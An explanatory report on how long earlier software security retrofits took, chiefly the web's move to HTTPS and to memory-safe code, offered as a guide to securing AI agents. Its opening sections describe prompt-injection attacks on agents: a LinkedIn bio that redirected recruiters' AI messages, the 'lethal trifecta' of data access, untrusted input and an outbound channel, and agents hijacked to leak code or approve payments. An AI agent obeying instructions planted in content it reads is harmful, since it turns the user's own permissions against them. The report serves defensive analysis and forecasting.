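# How long past software security retrofits took, and what that implies for AI agents

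## What a security retrofit is and how to time one

A security retrofit adds protection to a technology already in wide use. Software has needed many, because developers usually release a product first and secure it once attacks have exposed its weak points. The internet began this way. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that the academics who used it in the 1970s largely trusted one another and regarded strong barriers between machines as futile and unwelcome. That attitude became hard to defend after November 1988, when a self-replicating program, the Morris worm, disabled over 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those then connected. The repairs that followed took decades, and some are still going on.

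AI agents now need a repair of the same general kind. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, email, files or code, and organisations are deploying agents while the security standards for them are still immature. No one can yet observe how long this repair will take, but three earlier ones offer some evidence: the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS, the move to memory-safe code, and the patching of industrial control systems. Comparisons with them need care because there are several defensible answers to how long each one took.

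### How an agent reaches its tools

NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The model only produces text. When it writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to open a web page or send an email, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is done.

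The most widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says that every new data source previously needed its own custom connector. Connecting ten agents to a hundred tools could therefore require a thousand connectors, whereas a shared standard requires only 110 implementations, one for each agent and each tool. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, a small program that exposes the tool's functions, and the agent's application contains an MCP client that connects to the server.

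By February 2026, about fifteen months after MCP's release, one count had found more than 70,000 potential MCP servers. Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. Such fast growth matters for timing because a retrofit gets harder as the installed base grows.

### Prompt injection

A language model processes its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of tokens, which are fragments of words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nothing built into that stream separates the two. The model can therefore mistake a sentence in an email or a web page for an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this mistake to give an agent instructions.

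Tom's Hardware reported a harmless case in *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* (2026). A software developer, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a note to the "About" section of a LinkedIn profile. The note told any AI that read it to address the developer as "My Lord" and to write only in Old English suitable for the year 900. The developer then received a message about a job at a financial-crime company that opened with "My Lord Arthur" and continued in something close to Old English. The developer only had to edit a public profile and needed no access to the recruiter's software.

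The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a sentence inside a text for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 model abandon the translation. Willison later credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May. Goodside's early examples involved programs that did little beyond returning text. *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) extended the problem to applications that retrieve outside text and call other software. It describes working attacks on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, by people who never touched the victim's prompt.

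Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the username box and the database will run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison at first hoped to find an equivalent for language models, but four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), admitted to having no reliable remedy.

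The harm a successful injection can cause depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, singles out the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might control, and a way to send information out. An attacker who can get text to such an agent can probably make it fetch the data and pass it on. A tool that reads email supplies the first two capabilities, since anybody can send an email. MCP makes it easy to assemble all three by accident, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. One MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, had all three by itself. It could read public comments from anyone, read private code, and publish changes containing the private material.

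Attackers can do more than steal data. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from other countries, describes a hypothetical agent that handles procurement. Its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's authority, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its high privileges on behalf of someone with low ones. This risk is why reading untrusted text is much more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot that can only reply.

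### The three earlier retrofits

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, originally sent everything unencrypted, so anyone on the route between a reader and a site could read or alter a page. HTTPS is the encrypted and authenticated version. The web could move to it only as individual site operators obtained certificates and changed their settings.

Programs in older languages such as C and C++ can read or write the wrong part of memory, and attackers have long used such errors to take over machines. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, prevents most of these errors, but only in the code that developers write or rewrite in it.

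Industrial control systems are the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The designers of many older systems did not expect them to be connected to the internet. Patching a control system can mean stopping a plant, so owners often use a compensating control instead, a protection placed around a system they cannot fix. For example, they may isolate the system from the internet.

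### Four dates

Any duration needs a start and an end, and a retrofit offers several candidates for each. Four dates cover most of what a forecaster needs:

- **The danger was shown.** Someone demonstrated the attack in public, or used it.
- **A fix existed.** A working remedy was available for others to adopt, for example as a published standard.
- **The fix became cheap.** An ordinary operator could adopt it without specialist help or a noticeable bill.
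- **The fix became the default.** New users got the protection without asking for it.

Suppose researchers demonstrate an attack in 1990, a standards body publishes a remedy in 2000, a free tool automates the remedy in 2015, and the main vendors switch it on for everyone in 2020. The retrofit took thirty, twenty or five years, depending on the starting date. Users were exposed to a known danger for thirty years, the published remedy took twenty years to reach general use, and adoption took five years once cost was no longer the obstacle. All three figures are correct, but a forecast that uses five years for a technology whose fix is still expensive will be far too short.

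SQL injection is a real case with the same spread. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the first descriptions to the 1990s and the peak of attacks to around 2010, and considers the flaw rare in websites today. The retrofit could therefore have taken nearly thirty years counting from the first descriptions, or at most fifteen counting from the peak. The gap is similar for HTTPS, because the technical pieces were in place by the late 1990s but most websites did not use them until many years later.

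The end date of a retrofit is also hard to define. A new default reaches new installations first, and old ones may keep running without the protection until their owners update them. "Finished" could reasonably mean that half of all installations are protected, or nine tenths, or nearly all.

For agents, the date the danger was shown is fairly clear. It is 2022 for prompt injection in general, or February 2023 for the version that works through retrieved text. The date of the fix is harder to set. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a remedy as complete as the parameterised query, because a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. If that is right, a forecaster who waits for a complete fix may never have an end date. The forecaster can still time something more modest, such as the spread of controls that limit what a misled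 agent can do, but has to state that choice in advance.

### What to count

The dates mark the start and end of a retrofit. People commonly use four quantities to measure progress in between.

Coverage can be measured by use or by systems. Coverage by use is the share of activity that passes through the protected version, such as the share of web pages that people load over HTTPS. Coverage by systems is the share of systems that have the protection, such as the share of websites that support HTTPS. The two can differ widely. If ten large sites out of a thousand receive 80% of all visits, and only those ten adopt a protection, coverage is 80% by use and 1% by systems. Large operators tend to adopt earlier, so coverage by use is generally higher than coverage by systems. The many small or neglected sites, devices or deployments that adopt last are called the long tail.

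An obvious measure of progress on memory-safe code is the share of newly discovered vulnerabilities that come from memory errors. This share is closer to what people care about than a count of lines of Rust, but it also changes when researchers look in different places or when other kinds of flaw become more common. For industrial equipment, the natural unit is the patched device. Counting patched devices misses compensating controls, such as cutting a controller off from the internet. That controller still counts as unpatched, even though an attacker would find it much harder to reach.

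None of these measures is right in general, but mixing them makes a comparison misleading, because a retrofit measured by use will look faster than one measured by systems even if the two went equally well. The same choice arises with agents, since a census of MCP servers counts an abandoned experiment the same as a server that handles millions of requests.

### The logistic curve and the 10-to-90 time

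The adoption of a new technology often follows an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as only the reluctant remain. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here f(t) is the fraction of the population that has adopted by time t, t0 is the moment at which half has adopted, and k sets the steepness. A convenient measure of speed is the 10-to-90 time, the number of years that a protection takes to go from 10% to 90% of the population being counted. It depends on k alone:

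- At f = 0.1 the denominator equals 10, so e^(-k(t - t0)) = 9 and t = t0 - (ln 9)/k.
- At f = 0.9 the denominator equals 10/9, so e^(-k(t - t0)) = 1/9 and t = t0 + (ln 9)/k.
- The difference is 2(ln 9)/k, and since ln 9 is about 2.197, the 10-to-90 time is 4.39/k.

Two observations are enough to estimate k, because the formula rearranges to ln(f/(1 - f)) = k(t - t0), which is a straight line in t. If a hypothetical protection covers 20% of systems at the start of 2010 and 50% at the start of 2014, the left-hand side rises from ln(0.25) = -1.386 to zero in four years, so k is 1.386/4, or about 0.347 per year. The 10-to-90 time is then 4.39/0.347, or about 12.7 years, running from the second half of 2007 to the first half of 2020.

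Going from 50% to 90% takes 6.3 years on this curve. The long tail from 90% to 99% takes another 6.9 years, even though it includes less than a quarter as many systems.

The 10-to-90 time leaves out the years before a fix reaches 10% adoption. A fix that sat unused for twenty years and then took twelve to go from 10% to 90% has the same 10-to-90 time as one that started spreading immediately and also took twelve. For security, this early wait can easily be the longer part, so it needs a separate figure, which is the number of years from when a fix first existed to when it reached 10%.

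### The Bass model

The logistic curve describes a shape without saying what drives it. The economist Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, started from an assumption about behaviour, namely that the timing of a person's first purchase is related to how many others have already bought. Bass tested the resulting model on eleven consumer products, found that it predicted the peak of sales and its timing well, and used it for a long-range forecast of colour television sales. In terms of the adopted fraction f, the model is:

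df/dt = (p + qf)(1 - f)

The left side is the rate at which the population adopts. On the right, (1 - f) is the fraction that has not yet adopted, and (p + qf) is the yearly rate at which those remaining adopt. The coefficient p is the part of that rate that doesn't depend on what others do. It represents outside pressure such as advertising or, for a retrofit, a legal requirement. The coefficient q measures how strongly existing adopters draw in the rest, whether through imitation, through word of mouth, or because the product becomes more useful as others adopt it. When p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve, with k equal to q.

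Values around p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 are typical of consumer products and give a 10-to-90 time of about 9.5 years. If q were zero and p unchanged, it would be 73 years. Most of the speed of ordinary product adoption therefore comes from people following other people.

For security, q may often be low. Bucknall and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which a secure protocol brings each adopter a negligible benefit unless everyone else adopts too. The insecure version also already has all the users, so imitation favors it over the secure one. A retrofit in that position depends heavily on p, which can jump in a single year when a government issues a mandate or a large vendor changes a default, so one fixed pair of coefficients will fit the history badly. The model still helps sort causes into outside pressure and imitation, but its typical values come from products that people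 wanted to buy, and are probably a poor guide to a protection whose benefits the buyer may never see.

### Forecasting from three cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to make a starting estimate. The forecaster first asks how long similar repairs took, then adjusts for what is different about the new one. Starting with past cases helps because estimates built up from a project's details tend to leave out delays that nobody thought of, whereas past durations already include them.

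It is debatable whether agents belong in a class with older software. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request for comments on agent security widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adaptation. Bucknall and colleagues see a structural likeness between internet protocols and agent protocols, since both become more valuable as more people use them and are therefore hard to change later. They also concede large differences, because public research money paid for the internet's protocols over decades, while companies built the agent protocols in months. David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. That objection mainly concerns when, or whether, a fix exists. It applies less to how fast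 operators adopt a partial fix once they have one, so the older cases are still useful for estimating the speed of adoption.

Three cases are very few, even if we generously assume that agents are another draw from the same pool. Under that assumption, the new duration is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, so it has a one-in-four chance of being shorter than the shortest past case and the same chance of being longer than the longest. The range of the past cases therefore has only a 50% chance of containing it. In practice the odds are worse, since the cases are well known because they mattered, and some of the same large technology companies took part in more than one of them.

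Averaging only completed retrofits causes a different kind of error, because it leaves out slow, unfinished ones and makes the average too short. IPv6, the replacement for the internet's original addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and still serves only about half of internet users. DNSSEC, which protects the directory that turns site names into addresses, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. Statisticians call such records censored, meaning that the true duration is unknown but has a known minimum. A forecaster would record IPv6 as "at least 28 years".

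Fitting a curve to an unfinished transition is also risky, because you can't tell from early data where adoption will stop. The invented protection that went from 20% to 50% between 2010 and 2014 reaches 90% in 2020 if everyone eventually adopts it. But a logistic curve that levels off at 60% passes through the same two points, with a higher k of 0.576, and never reaches 90%. Distinguishing the two curves requires data from the years when growth slows. Until those data exist, an estimate needs a range for the ceiling as well as for the speed.

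## Timing the web's move to HTTPS

HTTPS is the best measured of the three retrofits, because browser makers have counted encrypted page loads for more than a decade. The move was slow. Browsers could encrypt web pages in 1995, but Chrome, the most widely used browser, did not ask every user for permission before opening an unencrypted public site until 2026.

### What HTTPS protects and how a site adopts it

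HTTPS sends ordinary HTTP messages inside an encryption protocol called TLS, originally called SSL. It keeps pages private and unaltered in transit and stops an attacker from posing as the site. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017) note in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that HTTPS protects only against attackers on the network, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi. Such an attacker can still see the site's name and the length of the messages, and HTTPS does not fix flaws in the site's own code.

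To prove its identity, a site needs a certificate, a digital credential issued by a certificate authority, which is an organisation that browsers trust. According to *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), the owner had to show the authority that they controlled the site's address, often pay an annual fee that could run to hundreds of dollars, configure the server, and renew the certificate before it expired. Every image, script and advertisement on the page also had to come over HTTPS, because browsers flag or block HTTP content on an HTTPS page. Owners couldn't always arrange that. *A Deeper Look at Web Content Availability and Consistency over HTTP/S* (Paracha, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which 28% of HTTP-only sites relied on at least one outside script or style file that was available only over HTTP.

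The owner did all this work mainly to protect visitors. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of the first year of free certificates, attributes the long delay to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives.

### The four dates

The browser company Netscape released the SSL encryption protocol in 1995, almost as soon as online shops needed a safe way to receive card numbers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, documented HTTPS in May 2000.

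HTTPS became cheap to adopt on 3 December 2015, when Let's Encrypt opened to the public. This certificate authority, run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issues certificates for free. Its software can apply for a certificate, prove control of the domain and renew the certificate automatically.

It is less clear when HTTPS became the default. Some hosting companies began turning it on for their customers in 2016, browsers began warning about some HTTP pages in January 2017, and Chrome's stronger warning reached all users in October 2026.

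| Milestone | Date | Years until October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger recognised, first fix released | 1995 | 31 |
| HTTPS specification published | May 2000 | 26 |
| Free automated certificates | December 2015 | 11 |
| First browser warnings about HTTP pages | January 2017 | 10 |

### Different counts of the same web

In early 2017, Felt and colleagues at Google, Mozilla and Cisco used telemetry, the usage statistics that browsers send back to their makers, to measure how much people browsed over HTTPS. They also scanned servers to see how many sites supported it.

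The main telemetry metric, the strict page load, counts each new page that finishes loading. An extended version also counts moves within a page, such as when Facebook shows new content after a click without loading a new page. Chrome also recorded how long people looked at HTTP and HTTPS pages, and Firefox recorded individual requests, which can number in the hundreds for a single page.

The share of page loads that use HTTPS is sensitive to browsing habits that have nothing to do with security. Felt and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob both search Google for "cats" and read the same nine results in the same order. Google uses HTTPS and the nine sites do not. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so she loads Google once and the results nine times, and 10% of her page loads are encrypted. Bob uses one window and presses "Back" between results, which reloads Google each time, so 50%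 of his page loads are encrypted.

Counting requests creates a different distortion, because pages that make more requests count for more. If someone visits one HTTP page that makes a single request and one HTTPS page that makes nine, 90% of the requests are encrypted but only half of the pages are. At the end of 2015, HTTPS accounted for about 40% of page views but about 65% of requests, according to Mozilla (2016).

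The spread among the results for February 2017 is wide:

| What Felt and colleagues counted | HTTPS share |
|---|---|
| Extended page loads, Chrome on Windows, US | 77% |
| Viewing time, Chrome on Windows, US | 76% |
| Strict page loads, Chrome on Windows, US | 63% |
| Strict page loads, Chrome on Android, US | 57% |
| 100 top non-Google sites, HTTPS by default | 44% |
| About a million sites, HTTPS available | 40% |
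| About a million sites, HTTPS by default | 10% |

A site has HTTPS "by default" here if it redirects HTTP visitors to HTTPS. The gap between the top and bottom rows comes partly from that stricter test and partly from popularity, since a few large, heavily engineered sites accounted for much of people's browsing. Android scored lower than Windows, probably because phone users reach Facebook and Google Search through apps, so small sites make up more of their browser traffic.

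### Two adoption rates

Firefox has the longest series of data on the share of pages loaded over HTTPS. *Progress Towards 100% HTTPS, June 2016* (Aas, 2016) puts that share at 39.5% when Let's Encrypt opened in December 2015 and 42% by mid-April 2016, so 40% is a sound estimate for January 2016. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives an average of 66% for the end of 2017 (EFF, 2017).

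On the logistic curve, ln(f/(1 - f)) rises from -0.405 at 40% to 0.663 at 66%, an increase of 1.07 in two years. The growth rate k is therefore about 0.53 a year, and the 10-to-90 time is 4.39/0.53, or a little over 8 years.

The 10-to-90 time depends on where the curve ends. *Milestone* (Aas, 2017) reports nearly 58% HTTPS use for June 2017, and a curve ending there gives 9.2 years. The sample was also unrepresentative because only 0.7% of users of the standard Firefox release had opted in to telemetry.

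Chrome on Android moved faster. *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017) reports that Chrome's HTTPS share on Android rose from 42% to 64% in the year to October 2017. On a logistic curve through those two points, ln(f/(1 - f)) goes from -0.323 to 0.575, so k is 0.90 and the 10-to-90 time is 4.9 years. The curve gives 49% for February 2017. As a partial check, Felt and colleagues found that slightly less than half of Android page loads used HTTPS that month. However, Google changed Chrome's telemetry from opt-in to opt-out with version 54, released in October 2016, so the 42% and 64% figures may describe different groups of users.

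The implied time also varies by country in Schechter's figures for the same year. Japan went from 31% to 55%, which implies 4.4 years, while Brazil's rise from 50% to 66% implies 6.6 years and the US rise from 59% to 73% implies 7.0. Several large Japanese sites, including Rakuten and Yahoo Japan, made major progress towards HTTPS that year, and a handful of such decisions can move a country's share quickly. A forecaster should therefore treat 4.9 years as the pace of a fast year and about 8 as closer to the pace of the whole transition.

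Neither rate includes the early wait before HTTPS reached 10%. Extending the Firefox curve backwards puts that point in autumn 2012, about 17 years after SSL appeared. The wait may have been a few years shorter, because growth before 2014 was probably more gradual than the curve implies.

### Testing the Firefox rate

The Firefox curve reaches 90% in November 2020. We can test it against the HTTPS shares reported in four sources. *Let's Encrypt Has Issued a Billion Certificates* (Aas and Gran, 2020) gives the share for February 2020, the Linux Foundation for about five years after the launch, Tech Newsday's *Let's Encrypt issues three billionth certificate* for late 2022, and ISRG (2025) for late 2025.

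| Date | Curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 60% | 58% |
| February 2020 | 86% | 81% |
| Around the start of 2021 | 91% | 84% |
| November 2022 | 96% | 82% |
| Late 2025 | 99% | about 80% |

The forecast did well for a few months, was five points too high after two years, and then failed completely, because this series has never reached 90%. Chrome's series did, climbing from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelling off, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The Chrome Android curve passes 90% in August 2019 and 96% in October 2020, which fits that range.

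Much of the disagreement between the browsers comes from how Firefox counted. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that the old Firefox series understates HTTPS because of how it treats errors, cached pages, redirects and embedded frames. New counters, covering over 140 million users in January 2025, showed that 90.4% of page loads started as HTTPS and that the browser or site upgraded another 1.7%. The total of 92.1% is roughly ten points above the old series.

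Connections to local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, made up 5.5 points of the remaining 7.9%. A certificate authority can't certify an address like 192.168.0.1, because millions of networks use it and nobody owns it. Only 2.4% of page loads went to other addresses over plain HTTP. Excluding local connections, HTTPS covered about 97.5% of page loads.

Kerschbaumer and colleagues say another reason for the flattening is that more people came online in poorer countries, where HTTPS is less common. They found HTTPS rates of 96.8% for North America and 72.2% for ten of the least developed countries, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not measure how much the mix of users changed.

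The main error was assuming that the counted share would eventually reach 100%. A curve through the same two points that levels off at 84% has a k of 0.70 and gives 79% for February 2020, much closer to the observed 81%. Nobody could have picked that ceiling from the data available in 2017, but a forecaster could have asked which page loads could not practically be encrypted, such as those from local addresses.

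### What pushed adoption

Public attention to the insecurity of web traffic came before Let's Encrypt's free certificates. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic. Reports followed in 2014 that Verizon was inserting tracking codes into its customers' web requests, and in April 2015 researchers described China's "Great Cannon", a system that tampered with traffic in transit. Felt and colleagues write that many large websites switched to HTTPS in response, but two of their three examples acted before the disclosures. Gmail made HTTPS its default in January 2010, and Twitter had acted by February 2012. Still, the HTTPS share in Firefox rose from under 30% in 2014 to 39.5% before Let's Encrypt opened, so its free certificates cannot explain the start of the rise.

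In August 2014 Google's search engine began to favour HTTPS sites slightly, and site owners care a great deal about search rankings. Google described the ranking signal as very lightweight. Kerschbaumer and colleagues say only that it "presumably" helped, and neither they nor Felt and colleagues measured its effect.

The evidence for Let's Encrypt, which ISRG announced in November 2014, is much better. When it issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, EFF found that over 90% of the 2.5 million names covered had never had valid HTTPS before, so Let's Encrypt was doing much more than replacing paid certificates. Aas (2017) points out that the web took 20 years to reach 40% HTTPS and then gained 18 points in 19 months.

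*Let's Encrypt* (2020), a summary of the project's own research paper, reports that most HTTPS sites used its certificates by 2019, but a smaller share of the largest sites did. Of the top 100 sites, 83% had certificates that require checks on the organisation's identity, which Let's Encrypt does not offer. These companies could always afford a certificate, so something other than a lower price must have led them to adopt HTTPS.

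A White House memorandum of June 2015 required HTTPS on US federal websites. Those sites are a tiny part of the web, and Felt and colleagues do not credit the memorandum with any of the growth they measured.

Browser makers had more influence over commercial sites because they could withhold features. In April 2016, Chrome stopped giving insecure pages a visitor's location. Chrome and Firefox also required HTTPS for service workers, scripts that run in the background and let a site work offline. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among top sites to public demand and to sites wanting such features. This is their interpretation, which they did not test, and most of them worked for the two companies that set these rules.

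In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn users about HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. In October Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to any HTTP page where a user typed, and to all HTTP pages in its private browsing mode. From July 2018 it labelled every HTTP page.

The timing of large sites' move to HTTPS is consistent with the warnings having had an effect. Of 100 top sites that Google tracks, 24 used HTTPS by default in February 2016, 44 in February 2017, and 71 by October 2017. That is an increase of 20 sites in the year before the warnings had much time to work, and 27 in the eight months after. But Google had announced its plans in September 2016, so some site owners may have started work before any user saw a warning.

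Firefox page loads show a similar but weaker pattern. The value of k was about 0.41 in the first half of 2016, 0.51 over the following year and 0.68 in the second half of 2017. An error of one percentage point in a single reading would shift the last figure by about 0.09, and HTTPS use also varies with weekends and holidays, so this is at most weak evidence of acceleration.

By early 2017 all six pushes were acting at once, often on the same owners, so their effects can't be cleanly separated. EFF (2016) credited surveillance news, better server capacity, industry, government, browsers and Let's Encrypt together. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Let's Encrypt Hits One Billion Certificate Milestone*, Let's Encrypt's leaders attributed the growth to ease of use combined with incentives. The evidence supports at most a rough division, in which free certificates mattered more for small sites and pressure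 from browsers mattered more for large ones.

### The long tail of small sites

Felt and colleagues found that 87% of the 100 most popular sites supported HTTPS in some form in February 2017. The share was 70% for the top thousand, 60% for the top ten thousand and 40% for the full list of about a million. Among all servers that answered a scan of the internet's addresses, many of which were abandoned sites or home devices, 10% supported HTTPS.

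In August 2017, Mirian and colleagues looked for reasons why some sites supported HTTPS and others didn't. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 60% supported it, compared with 45% of the other 990,000. They expected that newer sites might be more likely to support HTTPS, and that server software compatible with Let's Encrypt's automatic tools would help. Neither was a useful predictor. Many recent sites had no HTTPS, and sites running compatible software were no more likely to have it.

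The choice of hosting company was a much better predictor of whether a site had HTTPS. The researchers signed up with eight providers as if they were small customers and tried to set up a secure site on each. Cloudflare, which also speeds up and protects other companies' sites, turned on HTTPS automatically for free, and 80.6% of the small sites using it had HTTPS. GoDaddy charged for a certificate on some of its plans, in one case $75, and 23.8% of its small sites had HTTPS. Among small sites that ran their own servers, 25.4% had it.

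This is a correlation, and it may arise because owners who care about security choose Cloudflare. The French host OVH also switched HTTPS on automatically for new sites, yet only 49.2% of its small sites had HTTPS, barely above the average. A likely reason is that sites created before the change stayed as they were.

Acting through hosts is far quicker than persuading site owners one by one. Mirian and colleagues calculated that if the 20 largest hosts of small sites moved all their customers, HTTPS support in the long tail would rise to 69%. Aas (2016) credits much of Let's Encrypt's early growth to bulk deployments by hosts such as OVH, WordPress.com and Shopify.

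Felt and colleagues forecast in 2017 that the long tail of sites would need five more years to move to HTTPS unless a tool, host or campaign produced a breakthrough. Their data support a similar estimate. The share of the million sites using HTTPS by default doubled from 5% to 10% in ten months, and a logistic curve through those two points reaches 90% near the end of 2021.

A later count suggests slower progress. Paracha and colleagues set out to crawl 110,000 sites, most of them from the top 100,000, and kept 68,369 (62%) that supported HTTPS. The true share was somewhat higher because they dropped some sites for unrelated reasons. Felt and colleagues had already found a share of 51% for the top 100,000 in 2017.

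Some sites also supported HTTPS only partly. Of the sites with HTTPS, 1.5% had at least one page that worked only over HTTP, and 3.7% had at least one that showed substantially different content over the two protocols. Such faults made browser makers cautious about changing the default for everyone.

### HTTPS in late 2026

The latest detailed figures for Chrome are from October 2025. Thompson and colleagues report that HTTPS carried nearly 97% of public-site page loads on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. When private addresses are included, the share falls to 95% on Windows and to 84% on Linux, probably because many Linux users are developers and system administrators who often connect to local machines.

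More recently, TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that 98.6% of requests from people on Cloudflare's network used encryption in the four weeks to mid-July 2026, compared with 87.8% of requests from bots. These figures cover only Cloudflare, whose customers are unusually likely to have HTTPS.

HTTPS coverage barely changed after 2020, and browser makers concluded that the last few percent of HTTP use would not disappear without further pressure. In March 2025, Mozilla released Firefox 136, which tries HTTPS first for every page and falls back to HTTP if that fails. Chrome had offered an optional setting since 2022 that asked users before opening an HTTP site, and in October 2025 Google went further than Mozilla by promising to turn it on for everyone a year later.

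Chrome turned on its warning before insecure HTTP connections by default for all users on schedule, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. They explain that the old "Not Secure" label was easy to overlook and appeared only after the browser had exposed the user's data. The label never appeared when an HTTP address immediately redirected to an HTTPS one, although an attacker could hijack that brief first connection.

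Chrome's warning about insecure sites is practical because users now rarely see it. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Chrome doesn't warn users again about a site they visit at least every two weeks. By default, it also doesn't warn them about local addresses and company intranets, which still have no easy way to get a trusted certificate.

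## Timing the move to memory-safe code

No one measures the use of memory-safe code worldwide the way browsers count page loads. The best record covers only Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. Android's repair went quickly once it began, but it began about thirty years after the first large attack. The repair of much other old code has barely started.

### What a memory error is

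C does not check whether data fits in the memory reserved for it, which allows an error called a buffer overflow. Suppose a C program reserves eight bytes for a username, and the next byte records whether the user is an administrator, with zero meaning no and anything else meaning yes. If a visitor types nine letters, the program copies the ninth over the zero and from then on treats the visitor as an administrator.

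A longer overflow can do more damage. The same region of memory holds return addresses, which set where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker can overwrite a return address so that it points to instructions in the same input, and so run any code they like. The first large attack of this kind was the Morris worm in 1988, which spread partly by sending 536 bytes to a network service that had reserved 512. A report for the US Air Force had described the technique in 1972.

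Another common error is the use-after-free, in which a program gives up a piece of memory and later uses it as if it still held the old data. Memory-safe languages prevent both errors. They check each access against the size of the buffer, so the ninth letter would stop the program or produce an error. Most of them prevent use-after-free with a garbage collector, which reclaims memory only when nothing refers to it any more. Garbage collection slows programs and causes pauses, which rules it out for much of an operating system. The Rust compiler instead rejects code that breaks its rules for using memory. Programmers can relax some of these rules inside blocks marked "unsafe", which they need in order to work with hardware or C code.

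### Two retrofits with different dates

The software industry has responded to memory errors in two ways. The earlier was to add protections, called mitigations, that left the errors in place but made them harder to exploit.

A stack canary is a secret value placed in front of the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the canary, and the program detects the change and stops. Crispin Cowan and colleagues published StackGuard, the best-known early version, in 1998, and Microsoft added a similar check to its C++ compiler in 2002. Non-executable memory prevents the processor from running instructions from areas meant for data. A Linux patch provided it for the stack in 1997, and Microsoft added it to Windows XP in August 2004. Address randomisation loads programs at unpredictable locations, so an attacker doesn't know which address to write. The PaX project released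 it for Linux in 2001, and Microsoft included it in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007.

The other repair is to replace C and C++ with a memory-safe language. Java had offered memory safety to ordinary applications since 1995, but programmers who needed close control of the machine had no mature memory-safe option until Rust 1.0 appeared in May 2015. Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019.

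| Milestone | Mitigations | Languages for low-level code |
|---|---|---|
| Danger shown | 1988 | 1988 |
| Fix existed | 1997–2001 | 2015 |
| Fix became cheap | 2002–2007 | About 2023, for new Android code |
| Fix became the default | 2004–2007, on Windows | 2025 at the earliest, for new Android code |

The last two dates for languages are judgements. *Rust in Android* reports that Rust changes have needed less rework than C++ changes since 2023, and that Google's Android developers added slightly more Rust than C++ in the first three quarters of 2025, after subtracting deletions. Based on those dates, the mitigations took up to 19 years from the first large attack, and memory-safe languages took at least 37 years, even counting only one company's new code.

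Mitigations spread faster because a software maker could recompile its program, or a user could install an update, without anyone rewriting code. This ease may have delayed the move to memory-safe languages. Each mitigation defeated existing attacks for a while, so a company could make real progress without changing its C code, but the errors remained. None of the three mitigations would reliably stop the error caused by the nine-letter username, which doesn't affect a return address, and attackers found ways around all of them.

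In September 2024, Google described mitigations as a recurring burden that makes security compete with a product's other requirements. It made a similar criticism of fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. Fuzzing finds many flaws but misses others, and teams have to keep running it and fixing what it finds. After decades of such defences, memory errors typically accounted for 70% of vulnerabilities across the industry, according to Google.

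Nobody has measured how long mitigations delayed the move to memory-safe code, and they can't explain the whole wait. They may have weakened demand for a language like Rust in the 2000s, but before 2015 an operating system team had little to move to, whatever its incentives. The four years between Rust 1.0 and Android's change of direction could easily have passed because the language and its tools were still immature.

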